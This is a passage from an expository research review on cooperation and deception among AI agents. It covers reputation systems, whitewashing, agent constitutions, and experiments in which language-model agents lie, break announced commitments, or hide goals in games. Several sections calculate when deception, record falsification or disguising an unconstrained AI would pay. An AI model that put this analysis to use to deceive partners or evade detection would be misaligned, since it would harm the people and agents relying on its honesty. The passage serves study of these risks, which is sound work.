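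Defection by everyone remains an equilibrium whatever agents can see, so records make cooperation possible but don't guarantee it. Heller and Mohlin add that slightly costly messages before play would make cooperation the only stable outcome in games where defecting is more tempting against a defector. Newcomers could then use Robson's secret handshake to destabilize the inefficient equilibria.

### Missed actions and missing reputations

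Agents will not see everything other agents do, but this need not weaken cooperation. *Incomplete Reputation Information and Punishment in Indirect Reciprocity* (Kim and Murase, 2025) models a donor that decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that a recipient gains more. Everyone agrees on whether each agent's reputation is good or bad, and donors help only recipients with a good reputation. If nobody sees what a donor does, its reputation does not change.

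Suppose that helping takes 1 point from the donor and gives the recipient 3, as in the running game. If others see every action, a donor that refuses to help a recipient with a good reputation saves 1 point but loses the 3 it would have received on its next turn as a recipient. If others see only one action in four, the refusal has a one-in-four chance of giving the donor a bad reputation. That reputation then lasts four turns on average, with a loss of 3 points on each, so the expected loss is still 3. The conditions for cooperation are therefore the same at any rate of observation, provided that agents stay long enough to face the consequences of their actions.

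This seems to contradict the earlier result that cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unstable whenever observability, p, is below 1. But the agents in the two models miss different information. In the earlier model, an agent that doesn't see its partner's preferences has no other information to act on in their only match. In Kim and Murase's model, the donor always sees a reputation. That reputation sometimes isn't updated after an action, but it is updated the next time somebody sees one.

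A second version of their model is closer to low p, because the donor sometimes has to choose without seeing the recipient's reputation. Cooperation then requires that the probability of seeing it times the benefit exceed the cost. At the running values, the probability must be above one third. If donors can also punish recipients with a bad reputation, paying 0.5 to take 4 from them, the threshold falls to one seventh.

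Even the higher threshold is much less strict than requiring p to be exactly 1. Selfish agents have a strict incentive to help in this model, so a few unseen defectors do not change how the others behave. The test is also easier because Kim and Murase consider only newcomers with different rules for when to help, while the deception model allows newcomers with any preferences.

Stable cooperation requires reputations that all agents share. If each agent forms its own opinion of the others, those opinions diverge when agents observe less, and cooperation becomes unstable.

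### False records and new identities

Heller and Mohlin assume that agents cannot manipulate what others see of their past, although the results allow for accidental errors. Kim and Murase give a formula for one such error, in which a defection is recorded as cooperation. For cooperation to survive under two well-known norms, with no other errors, the ratio of benefit to cost must exceed 1/(1 − e), where e is the share of defections mistaken for cooperation. At a ratio of 3, cooperation survives as long as fewer than two thirds of defections are mistaken for cooperation.

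The running values also show when deliberate falsification would do better than cooperation. Suppose a few newcomers can pass off a defection as cooperation with probability s. Over one turn as donor and one as recipient, a cooperator gives 1 and receives 3, for a net payoff of 2. A falsifier gives nothing and receives 3s on average, so it does better than the cooperators if its ability costs less than 3s − 2. In the original model, where a failed deception brings no extra loss, the cost only has to be below s for a deceiver to do better.

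| Chance that the deception succeeds | Cost needed to keep out agents that hide their preferences, without records | Cost needed to keep out agents that falsify their records |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Records protect cooperation well against unreliable liars, because a failed lie brings a loss. They add no protection against a falsifier that never fails, so the cost of deception still has to match the gain from deviating.

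Dropping a bad record may be easier than falsifying it. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) describes "whitewashing", in which someone with a bad record abandons that identity for a new one. In an open network where an identity is only a cryptographic key, creating a new one takes almost no effort. The norms that sustain cooperation when reputations are sometimes unavailable do not prevent this, because they require donors to help anyone whose reputation is unknown. An agent that changed its name after every defection would go on receiving 3 and giving nothing. If donors refused to help each new identity once, this agent would lose 3 for every 1 it saved, but every honest newcomer would also lose 3. One owner could also run many identities that praise each other and denounce its competitors.

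The operator of an AI agent could earn a good record with one model and then run another under the same name. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that classic reputation systems assume fairly stable identities and do not directly deal with replaced code.

Experiments suggest that language-model agents can use reputations even without a central record. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested agents based on eight models, partly in donation games where no pair met twice. After each turn, the recipient could post a public message about the donor. Without messages, agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat or Llama 4 Maverick never helped in the open-ended version of the game, and those running GPT-4o Mini helped 36 per cent of the time. Public gossip increased cooperation. Agents gradually shunned persistent defectors and withstood some false gossip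 by checking it against their own experience. But Zhu and colleagues note that cooperation collapses if every recipient sends untruthful messages.

An agent's own memory of a partner is harder to falsify than gossip, which is a reason to deal with the same partner repeatedly. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated pairs of learners in a repeated donation game with a cost of 1 and a benefit of 2. About 6 per cent of runs ended in mutual cooperation when both learned selfishly, but most did when one of them instead pursued a high total payoff and a fair division of it. Selection favoured this kind of learner only if learning rules changed more slowly than the strategies they produced.

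### Choosing a partner

Agents that can leave a bad partner may not need to punish it. In *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice*, Wang and Wu (2026) replace random pairing with a market in which agents choose each other and agree on how to play. An outcome is stable if nobody wants to break an agreement and no two agents would both prefer to leave their partners for each other. Wang and Wu look for preferences whose holders are at least as fit as the holders of any rival preference, whatever each group's share of the population.

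Selfish preferences fail this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Selfish agents can choose any partner, but the only agreement they will keep is mutual defection, which gives each a payoff of 1. The preferences that Wang and Wu call "parochial efficient" pass in every game. An agent with these preferences wants the highest total payoff for the pair if its partner is of its own type, and gets no utility from any other match. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such agents pair with one another, cooperate and each get 3.

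"Morally constrained selfish" agents also pass when types are visible. They want a high payoff for themselves, but only from efficient play.

When types are hidden, these two kinds of agent can earn different payoffs. Suppose agents see only public labels and know how common each type is behind each label. In one of Wang and Wu's examples, efficient play gives one partner 4 and the other 2. Constrained agents stuck with 2 would like to pair up and share the better role, for an average of 3. But more than half of the agents with their label belong to a rival type that might accept the offer and then insist on the better role every time. The expected payoff from switching could then fall below 2, so the constrained agents keep their current partners and the rival type earns more.

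A parochial agent would leave a match with an outsider, because the match is worth nothing to it and any chance of finding its own kind is better. Wang and Wu prove that parochial efficient agents still do at least as well as any rival when types are hidden. Under random pairing, by contrast, hidden preferences lead back to mutual defection.

The proof compares payoffs only in stable outcomes, so it does not show that these agents are safe from mimics. A selfish agent would always break an agreement to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so it cannot share a label with parochial cooperators in a stable outcome. Something must therefore have exposed any mimics before the population reaches such an outcome. Wang and Wu suggest informally that agents could learn one another's types by watching who changes partners and how they then behave. This amounts to a public record, but a mimic that could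 keep changing its identity might prevent the population from ever reaching a stable outcome.

Until then, parochial agents would be easy to exploit. Even if only 1 per cent of the agents behind a label were genuine and the rest defected, a parochial agent would rather cooperate with a random one of them than stay with a known outsider. It would earn 0.03 on average from that choice.

### Refusing to trade with those who do not share

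Agents can also enforce a norm by shutting out anyone who breaks it, and even anyone who tolerates those who do. In *Interactive Alignment*, Chassang (2026) studies this among AI agents that run barley or hop farms. Barley farms meet hop farms at random, and the two can make beer if both agree to trade. Each farm then divides its beer between humans and its own expansion. Farms that invest more in expansion are more likely to replace farms that die.

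Farms get nothing in return for the beer they send to humans, so selection works against sending it. This makes the norm of sending beer harder to sustain than cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperators benefit one another. Each agent follows a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary language that its trading partner can read before deciding whether to trade.

Suppose some farms share half of their beer with humans. If these farms trade with everyone, selfish farms grow twice as fast and replace them. If they trade only with other farms that share, selfish farms cannot enter directly. But farms that share and trade with everyone can enter, because nobody refuses them. Once those farms are common, selfish farms have partners to trade with.

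"Norm enforcers" close this gap by also refusing any partner whose own rules are less strict than theirs. A few selfish farms can then trade only with each other and die out. But when selfish farms make up a share u of the population, they earn u and the enforcers earn (1 − u)/2, so selfish farms outcompete the enforcers once their share exceeds one third.

In a finite population, repeated mutations will sometimes push the selfish share above one third, which gives selfish farms the advantage. The opposite change is much rarer, because enforcers need more than two thirds of the population to regain the advantage. By Chassang's formula, if mutations are rare and equally likely in both directions, norm enforcers would average only about 0.2 per cent of a population of ten farms in the long run.

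"Pragmatic" norm enforcers share their beer with humans and exclude other types from trade only while they form a large enough majority. When they are fewer, they trade with everyone and keep their beer, so selfish farms have no advantage over them. Chassang proves that if the enforcers in this example share only when they make up more than two thirds of the population, and mutations are very rare, the population consists entirely of pragmatic enforcers at least half of the time.

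The simulations used OpenAI's gpt-6-luna for every decision. Each run lasted 100 rounds and began with 100 farms that had the same constitution. In every round, 40 farms died, their replacements inherited the constitutions of the farms that acquired them, and agents revised their constitutions based on recent results. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting constitution.

| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer produced | Trades completed |
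|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Altruism declined quickly. Both strict forms of enforcement slowed the decline, but over the last 20 rounds farms in the first three groups sent humans only about 6 per cent of their beer on average. The norm enforcers kept sending humans a higher share of their beer than the simple enforcers did, but delivered hardly any more beer because they turned down many trades. Agents weakened their commitments to humans step by step, or replaced them with notes about seeds and growth, and rarely became purely selfish at once.

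The pragmatic constitution in the simulations was milder than the one in the proof. It told agents to give humans 50 per cent of their beer if their trading partner was committed to sharing and 30 per cent otherwise. It also relaxed the trading restrictions whenever the average share sent to humans fell below 40 per cent. Farms under this constitution shared more than the others throughout, but their sharing declined too. The evidence for their advantage is moderate, because the p-values for the extra beer were about 5 per cent and the main runs used only one language model.

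A farm could deceive others by displaying a norm enforcer's constitution while keeping all its beer. It could then trade as freely as an honest farm and invest twice as much. Chassang names the visibility of constitutions as the main assumption to relax, and notes that it may be hard to check that an agent applies its constitution to every key decision. Enforcers could respond to an agent's past choices instead, but false records would then become a problem again. Pragmatic enforcers also rely on a figure for average sharing, and anyone able to falsify that figure could stop most of the enforcement.

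### An AI that can only cooperate

A promise is more credible if the agent making it cannot break it. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, analyse people who choose between a "moral" AI that always cooperates on their behalf and an unconstrained one that can also defect. Some people are conditional cooperators, who get extra utility from mutual cooperation, and the rest are selfish. Everyone can see which AI a partner uses, but not which type the partner is.

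Suppose that extra utility is 2 in the running Prisoner's Dilemma example. Without AI, conditional cooperators can cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With the moral AI, cooperation starts once they make up more than one fifth, because a conditional cooperator who meets a user of the moral AI knows it is safe to cooperate.

If conditional cooperators make up 40 per cent of the population, five eighths of them use the moral AI. They earn an average of about 1.31, while selfish people, who use the unconstrained AI and always defect, earn 1.75. Everyone would earn 1 without AI, so both groups gain, but the selfish group gains more and therefore grows. As the share of conditional cooperators falls towards 20 per cent, people stop using the moral AI and cooperation disappears.

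This failure involves no deception. Selfish people could imitate the moral AI's users only by choosing the same AI, which would force them to cooperate. The constraint makes its users trustworthy but does not protect them from partners who defect.

Ao and Wu find that this effect is weaker when the AI is harder to recognise. If people recognise a partner's AI only 80 per cent of the time, demand for the moral AI disappears once conditional cooperators fall to 25 per cent, so more of these cooperators survive.

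A leaky commitment has the opposite effect. Suppose the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10 per cent of the time, and partners cannot tell when. Conditional cooperators still cooperate with it, and its user can sometimes exploit them. Demand for the AI lasts until the share of conditional cooperators falls to about 19 per cent. If the AI left its user free in more than a quarter of matches, Ao and Wu's proof would no longer rule out selfish people using it as a disguise.

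The right to refuse a match can stop the decline. In one equilibrium everyone, including selfish people, uses the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Everyone earns 3, so neither group grows at the other's expense. But in other equilibria selfish people still earn more than conditional cooperators. If a refused match gives each side 0.5, such equilibria exist even when conditional cooperators make up only 10 to 17 per cent of the population. Without the right to refuse, nobody would use the moral AI in that range.

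Refusal also requires people to tell the two AIs apart. If everyone else used the moral AI, an unconstrained AI that passed as a moral one could defect and earn 4. Suppose the disguise works with probability s, and if it fails, the AI is refused and earns 1. The AI then earns 1 + 3s on average, minus the cost of the disguise, so it profits only if that cost is below 3s − 2, the same limit as for falsified records. A disguise that failed more than a third of the time would be unprofitable even if it cost nothing.

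## What deception costs a learned agent and how often it works

In Heller and Mohlin's model, whether an agent gains from lying depends on the cost of being able to deceive, k, and the chance that a deception works, q. The theorem takes both as given, and the rival views first disagree about how large they are for AI agents. If deceiving takes an AI agent real effort and often fails, the cost condition could keep cooperation stable. If it takes almost no effort, cooperation would need some other protection, such as a heavy loss when a deception fails. Researchers have measured how often AI agents lie in a variety of games, but they designed those experiments for other purposes, so k and q can only be inferred from them.

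### Why the ability to deceive should cost anything

Heller and Mohlin give two reasons why a higher cognitive level lowers fitness. The biological reason is that brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and species that live in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, so the ability to handle social life seems to take extra energy. The second reason also applies when types spread by learning. If an agent with limited capacity puts effort into learning to deceive, it has less left for learning other skills, so it does worse at practical problems.

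Computation is the closest thing an AI agent has to the energy an animal uses. An agent that plans a deception may have to process more text than one that states its aims, and its operator pays for that processing.

The second reason is harder to apply to language models. Developers train them on a wide range of text and tasks at once, and a model that learns to work out what a customer wants also learns much of what it needs to mislead that customer. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) speculate that models learn the structure of deception from human writing, and that later reinforcement learning may encourage deception where it earns more reward. If so, the ability to deceive comes with abilities developers wanted anyway, and its extra cost may be close to zero.

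Honesty could even cost more than deception. In the model, the agents with the lowest costs, those at level 1, cannot deceive anyone. Suppose instead that every AI agent comes out of general training able to deceive, and that making it honest lowers its payoff by 0.1 a match. Honest cooperators would then earn 2.9 a match with one another. A newcomer that had not been made honest, and that deceived them with probability q, would earn 3 + q, so it would spread however rarely its deception worked. Buyers could reverse this by paying more for honest agents.

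### Fixed and recurring costs

Because k is a cost per match, a one-off cost has to be spread over all the matches the agent plays. If training an agent to deceive costs 1,000 payoff units and the agent then plays a million matches, the training costs 0.001 per match. With g = 1, deception is then worthwhile if it works in more than one match in a thousand. Copying the agent lowers the cost per match further, because the developer can run many copies without repeating the training.

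Fixed costs matter more if deceptions go out of date. If other agents learn to recognise a trick after 2,000 matches and the deceiver then has to be retrained, the same 1,000 units are spread over only those matches, at 0.5 a match. The trick must then work more than half the time to be worthwhile. How well a fixed cost protects cooperation would therefore depend on how quickly potential victims adapt.

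Recurring costs are more likely to keep k well above zero. One is extra computation, but if this cost does not grow with the stakes, it protects cooperation only in small transactions. Deceiving could also make an agent worse at its main task, for example because it has to keep a false story consistent.

An operator has more control over penalties. Suppose g is 1 and deception works in 80 per cent of matches, so it gains 0.8 per match on average. If the operator catches the deceiver in one match in twenty, removing the profit takes a penalty of at least 16, more than five times what an agent earns by cooperating. If the operator catches the deceiver in half of its matches, a penalty of 1.6 is enough.

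In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) studied punishment in a public goods game. Five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool, which grows by 60 per cent before the group divides it equally. An agent gets back 0.32 tokens for each one it puts in, so keeping all 20 earns it 13.6 tokens more than contributing them. In some versions, one agent is the manager, who sees every contribution and can take three tokens from another agent for each token it spends. The manager can therefore cancel the gain from keeping all 20 by spending just over 4.5 tokens.

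Without a manager, Grok 3 agents contributed in 16 per cent of cases and Qwen Plus agents never did. With a manager, Grok always contributed and Qwen did so in 56 to 76 per cent of cases, though it continued to break promises. Seyedin and colleagues attribute the change to enforcement, but only the groups with a manager could communicate. In a separate experiment, communication alone raised Grok's contribution rate to 95 per cent and Qwen's to 62 per cent, so punishment may have added little. The form of punishment may matter, since most models lied more when it was anonymous. Even then, GPT-4o broke only 2.4 per cent of its promises.

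### How often agents lie and break promises

In Casey and colleagues' experiment, four agents choose among four rooms. Three contain food, and the fourth is a "death room" that takes a point from anyone who enters. An agent gets 2 points if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other agent, and nothing if three or more share. One agent knows which room is the death room, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. The researchers counted the informed agent as deceptive if it lured others towards the death room, made a false statement, or simply kept quiet.

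*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-shot games. Each model read what it and the other players had promised to do before choosing an action. The researchers had assigned the promises, so the models were breaking commitments they had not chosen. *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a companion study of repeated games, let three models make their own announcements. Groups of five agents played ten rounds, and in each round every agent planned in private, announced an action and then acted.

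| Experiment | What counted as deception | How often it occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Casey and colleagues, room game | Luring, false statements, or withholding the warning | 73% of games, from 6% to 100% by model |
| Shi and colleagues, one-shot games | Breaking an assigned promise | 57% of decisions, from 29% to 68% by model |
| Shi and colleagues, repeated games | Breaking the agent's own announcement | 0% to 98.6%, depending on model and game |
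| Seyedin and colleagues, public goods game | Contributing an amount clearly different from the one stated | 13.3% of Qwen Plus's explicit promises, far fewer for other models |

These figures don't give a general rate of lying, because the same model can behave very differently in different games. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements 97 per cent of the time in a game about sharing a restaurant bill, but 15 per cent of the time in one where the group's reward depended on its least hard-working member. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke an announcement in the second game.

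Small changes in what agents know can also affect how often they deceive. When Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from deceiving in 90 per cent of games to none. The other agents now seemed to press for the information, so an agent could no longer deceive them by staying quiet and had to lie outright. The number of games classified as deceptive because of false statements rose from 1 to 42 out of 392, mostly because agents denied knowing anything, but most models told the truth instead. Warning the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal had much less effect. Only Claude Opus 5 changed its behaviour substantially, and it still deceived in 76 per cent of games.

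In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026) found that agents in a competitive game about shared resources misreported their planned attacks even when nobody had told them they could lie. Explicit permission increased bluffing and diversion more than direct betrayal.

Some of this behaviour seems to take very little extra computation. Shi and colleagues had another model read the reasoning behind more than 20,000 broken promises in the one-shot games. Most of it showed no sign of awareness that a promise was being broken, as though the agent had just looked for the action with the highest payoff. In the repeated-game conditions where deception was most common, more than 90 per cent of broken announcements were already part of the agent's private plan. But the researchers had asked agents to plan both the announcement and the action, so this doesn't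 show that deception requires such planning.

### Longer reasoning and honesty

Reasoning for longer can make a model more honest. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models dilemmas in which being honest meant losing something. In one, a manager praises someone for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake means losing a raise. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured the honest option about 80 per cent of the time. They favoured it more often when they first reasoned for 1 to 64 sentences, and longer reasoning generally increased honesty further.

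Yuan and colleagues also found that deceptive answers were less stable than honest ones. Rewording the question, asking again or adding noise to the model's internal activity often changed a deceptive answer to an honest one, but rarely did the reverse. They suggest that reasoning similarly moves the model from deceptive answers towards its more stable honest default.

Evidence from games suggests the opposite. Casey and colleagues cite Taylor and Bergen, who found that models with stronger reasoning misrepresented their intentions more often. The results from Casey and colleagues are consistent with this, though uneven. Claude Sonnet 5 deceived in 59 per cent of games, and the two more capable Claude models deceived in every game. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90 per cent of games and the less capable GPT-5.6 Terra in 6 per cent.

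The two sets of results measure different things. Yuan and colleagues asked models what somebody should do in a moral dilemma, while the games told agents to maximise a score. Their experiment also compared the same model with more and less reasoning, whereas comparisons between different models involve many other differences in training.

In Heller and Mohlin's model, an agent's willingness to deceive depends on its preferences and is separate from its ability to deceive. Longer reasoning might make current AI models more honest by default but also better at deceiving when they try. If AI agents fit Heller and Mohlin's model and deception benefits the agents that use it, the few willing to deceive would become more common, so the honesty of the average agent would protect against deception only temporarily.

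### Whether lying pays

Agents gain little from deception in Casey and colleagues' room game. If everyone knew which room was the death room, two agents could share one food room and the others could have a food room each, for a total of 6 points and an average of 1.5. An informed agent that sends another agent to the death room can have a food room to itself and get 2 points, while the group's total falls to 5. Deception therefore gains an agent half a point on average, assuming it would otherwise be equally likely to get any of the places in the food rooms.

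In practice, even that gain largely disappeared. The informed agent had a food room to itself in 91 per cent of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive behaviour. Honesty did the informed agent little harm, partly because other agents often ignored its warnings. At least one of them entered the death room in 81 per cent of the games in which the informed agent named it openly. Agents that expressed doubt about a warning entered the death room 44 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those that did not.

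The result was different when the other agents listened. Casey and colleagues ran the game with Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and made it more honest, either by adjusting its internal activity as it ran or by training it further. Deception fell from 86 per cent of games to zero with the strongest adjustment and to 6 per cent with the training. The share of games in which the agent had a food room to itself also fell, from 80 per cent to 27 and 37 per cent respectively. If it shared with one other agent in the remaining games, the strongest adjustment lowered its average score from 1.8 to about 1.3, a loss close to the half point calculated above. But the other agents also responded faster and could take a food room before the honest agent did, which contributed to the loss.

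The one-shot games in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* measure temptation more directly. Shi and colleagues calculated how much an agent could gain by breaking its promise if everyone else kept theirs. When all the promises are the same, this equals the deviation gain, g. Models broke their promises 73 per cent of the time when doing so benefited them without harming the group, and 38 per cent of the time when it benefited them but harmed the group, as defection does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Models therefore often passed up gains that would have harmed others, at least when nothing in the experiment selected for models that took them.

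Hidden aims can also harm a group without helping the agent that has them. In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) used Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify a few hidden enemies. They secretly gave one player the goal of surviving instead of helping its team. When that player was on the villagers' side, the village won 13.75 percentage points less often on average, though most of the individual declines were not statistically significant. The player did not survive significantly more often.

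### When unequal models meet

The best evidence that some models can profit from others comes from the restaurant game in Shi and colleagues' repeated experiment. The game is a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which diners split the bill equally and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Everyone earns 3 if all order cheap and 2 if all order expensive. A diner who alone orders the expensive dish earns 6.8, so g is 6.8 − 3 = 3.8.

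| Group | Payoff to each Llama-4-Maverick agent | Payoff to each of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Five Llama agents | 2.99 | – |
| Five GPT-5.2 agents | – | 2.00 |
| One Llama agent and four GPT-5.2 agents | 0.82 | 2.37 |
| One Llama agent and four Claude Opus 4.6 agents | 0.02 | 2.62 |

For the mixed groups, the table shows the results when Llama announced first. When it announced last, knowing what the others had announced, it did even worse, earning 0.23 with the GPT agents and −0.10 with the Claude agents. Shi and colleagues conclude that Llama treated announcements as commitments, while the other models treated them as non-binding.

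If the other four agents always ordered the expensive dish, the payoffs also show how often Llama cooperated. Each time Llama ordered the cheap dish, it would have lost 3.8 and each of the others would have gained 1.2. Both payoff columns then imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about 31 per cent of rounds with the GPT agents and 52 per cent with the Claude agents. These figures may not measure q, because Llama may cooperate for reasons unrelated to what others announce. In groups of its own kind, it ordered the cheap dish almost every time, even though the other Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive one. Separating the effect of deception from a general tendency to cooperate would require a version of the game without announcements.

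Lying gained nothing when GPT and Claude agents played each other. In the first round, both kinds of agent announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one about 90 per cent of the time. By the fourth round they were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. They earned 2 each throughout, because no agent acted on the false announcements. So q depends heavily on the victim, and a success rate measured against one model may do little to predict the rate against another.

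A stronger model can also do better than a weaker one without lying. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026), nine models from three providers took part in 9,840 negotiations over quantity and price. Only the buyer knew how strong demand was, which gave it a possible reason to understate demand. Liang and Xu measured the agreed terms, not whether the agents' statements were true.

Among one provider's models, the more capable one usually got more of the gains from trade. Against the same GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9 per cent and a GPT-5-mini buyer got 35.2 per cent. Swapping the buyer and seller roles between two unequal models changed the split by about 17 percentage points. The weakest models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2 per cent of negotiations, while the strongest never did. An agent can gain as much from a partner that accepts a bad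 contract by mistake as from one it has deceived.

Capability poorly predicted how well models bargained with those from other providers. Alibaba's most capable Qwen model was the weakest seller in those pairings, keeping only 27 per cent of the gains. The discount factors in the prompts, which set how much value agents lost by delaying, explained 90 per cent of the variation that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design. They contrast their results with Anthropic's Project Deal, in which Claude agents traded employees' belongings and the more capable agents consistently sold for more and bought for less. Choosing a stronger model would therefore give an operator a reliable advantage over weaker versions of the same model, but not necessarily over another company's models.

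*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) reports that negotiating agents could mostly infer what the other side wanted but failed to use this knowledge over several rounds. Opening offers and immediate concessions influenced the result more than any longer plan did. In Heller and Mohlin's model, by contrast, a successful deceiver always makes the best use of what it sees, so the model may overstate how much deep reasoning currently benefits an AI agent.

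### Deceiving and detecting as separate skills

Heller and Mohlin's single cognitive level covers both deceiving and seeing through deception, but in language models the two abilities seem to come apart.

In the game Among Us, impostors try to eliminate the rest of a crew without being identified. In their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) rated models separately on deceiving and on detecting deception. The researchers' summary of the paper suggests that the leading models won more because they were better at deceiving, not at detecting deception. *WOLF* (2025) describes the same imbalance in earlier experiments. In one, GPT-4 lied convincingly as an impostor, but agents were poor at identifying impostors. In another, models that lied were also easy to deceive.

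These experiments used older models, so the gap may have changed since. Mirakhor (2026) built a larger test, AmongUs-X, with 21 model families and more than 8,700 games. It prompts agents for their beliefs at fixed points during meetings, so researchers can tell whether an agent won by misleading others or in some other way.

Two studies of hidden roles suggest that public conversation gives deceivers away less than one might expect. Kao, Vats and Davis (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Text*, simulated 35 games of Mafia, which is similar to Werewolf, using GPT-4o. A detector was worse at identifying the hidden team from these games than from 28 games between people. This could mean that the models deceived well, or that their honest players gave the detector too little to work with. Fauchard and colleagues found that changing a player's secret goal clearly altered its private reasoning but had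 little visible effect on what it said in public. (Reading a model's reasoning or internal activity might therefore reveal more than questioning it.)

If agents are better at lying than at detecting lies, two copies of the same model could deceive each other. Heller and Mohlin's results still hold if the probability of this is small, but they then guarantee cooperation only in matches without deception.

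Suppose, with the running payoffs, that level-1 agents can deceive one another with probability 0.1, and that the existing agents cooperate even when they could exploit their partner. They earn 3 each. A newcomer that defects whenever its deception works earns 3.1 on average against them, with no extra cognitive cost, so it spreads. Once everyone behaves like this, each agent exploits its partner in a tenth of its matches and is exploited in another tenth, and the average payoff falls to 2.8. The cost of reaching a higher level does not prevent this, because the deceivers stay at level 1, the lowest level.

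### If a deceiver cannot tell whether it has succeeded

In the model, a failed deception brings no extra loss, because the deceiver knows that the deception has failed and can still cooperate. The following variation removes that knowledge. It is this reference's own variation, not a result from Heller and Mohlin.

Suppose that a deceiver in the Prisoner's Dilemma can't tell whether it has succeeded and always defects. If the deception works, its victim cooperates and it earns 4. If the deception fails, its partner sees what it is facing and defects too, so it earns 1. On average it earns

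4q + (1 − q) − k = 1 + 3q − k.

Cooperators earn 3 with one another, so even if the ability to deceive costs nothing (k = 0), a rare deceiver has no advantage when q is at most 2/3, and cooperation survives. At exactly 2/3, the deceiver and the cooperators earn the same, which causes the same technical problem as when g equals c. If k is above zero, the limit rises to (2 + k)/3. The same limit applied earlier to falsified records and to an unconstrained AI posing as a moral one.

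When k is zero, the limit does not depend on the stakes. Doubling every payoff doubles both what a deceiver gains from success and what it loses from failure, so q must still exceed 2/3. The risk of failure therefore gives as much protection in a large transaction as in a small one, while a fixed cost of computation gives less as the stakes rise.

Imperfect knowledge of whether its deception worked would not help a deceiver against the strict cooperators in the theorem. Suppose it judges this correctly 99 per cent of the time and tries to cooperate when it thinks it has failed. A cooperator that has seen through it still faces a small chance of defection, and strict cooperators defect whenever there is any such chance. The deceiver then does better by defecting every time, so the limit remains 2/3. Cooperators that tolerate a small risk of defection would lose this protection, because they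 would keep cooperating.

As in the original model, cooperators are protected only against small groups of deceivers. If deception costs nothing and works half the time, a rare deceiver earns 2.5. But if deceivers cooperate with one another, they earn more than the cooperators once they make up over a sixth of the population.

The rules of an interaction partly determine whether AI agents know if their deception has worked. In Casey and colleagues' game, everyone immediately sees which room each agent chooses, so a deceiver that waits can check whether its lie has worked. In Shi and colleagues' repeated games, agents choose without seeing what the others will do. An operator might therefore protect cooperation, without raising the cost of deception, by making both sides commit before either sees the other's choice. This would work only if the agents could not infer success from their conversation.

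### What an estimate of the cost would require

None of these experiments estimates c, the effective cost of deception, for AI agents. Most measure how often agents lie, which does not show what the ability to deceive costs or how often deception changes a victim's behaviour.

To measure k, researchers could train versions of a model that differ as little as possible except in their ability to deceive, and compare how well they do at everything else. They would then have to add the extra computation, the expected penalties and a share of the training cost that depends on how many matches the agent plays before it needs retraining. They would have to convert all of these to the same units as the game's payoffs. If fitness means the chance that an operator keeps or copies an agent, for example, they would need to know how much a slower response or a worse result reduces that chance.

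To measure q, researchers would need to compare matches with and without deception and estimate how often a false message leads a cooperator to take an exploitable action when it would otherwise have protected itself. They should test deception against the cooperative agents that are common in the population, since the success rate against an unusually trusting model could be misleading. They would also need to record whether the deceiver could tell that it had succeeded, because this changes the condition that the cost of deception has to meet.

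Researchers would have to test many deceivers, including weak ones, because the most skilful deceiver may not have the lowest ratio of cost to success. An agent with a cost of 0.05 per match that succeeds one time in ten has a ratio of 0.5, while one with a cost of 0.9 that always succeeds has a ratio of 0.9. With a deviation gain of 0.7, only the first agent could profitably enter a population of cooperators.

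Any estimate might also go out of date quickly. In the restaurant game, a group of Claude Opus 4.6 agents broke all their announcements in the first round but only 6 per cent in the second, after seeing the results. If victims adapt that quickly, researchers would have to measure how the success rate changes with experience and how much effort a deceiver needs to find a new trick.

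## Whether AI agents can read one another's objectives

The cost condition keeps cooperation stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma only if every agent that is not deceived sees its partner's preferences (p = 1). People cannot see each other's preferences this well, but Chassang argues that for AI agents observability is "a design choice rather than a biological constraint". A developer can publish a system's instructions, release its code or let outsiders test it. These give a partner some information about the system, but none of them is the utility function, which is what agents in the model see.

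| What another agent might see | What it reveals | What it leaves open | Who has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated objectives | What the developer or operator says the agent should do | Whether the agent acts on them, and what private instructions it also has | Anyone, if the developer publishes them |
| Code and weights | In principle, how the agent turns any input into an action | What a large neural network will do, short of running it | The developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
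| Internal activations | Some of what the network represents as it works | Which representations drive its choices | Whoever runs the model |
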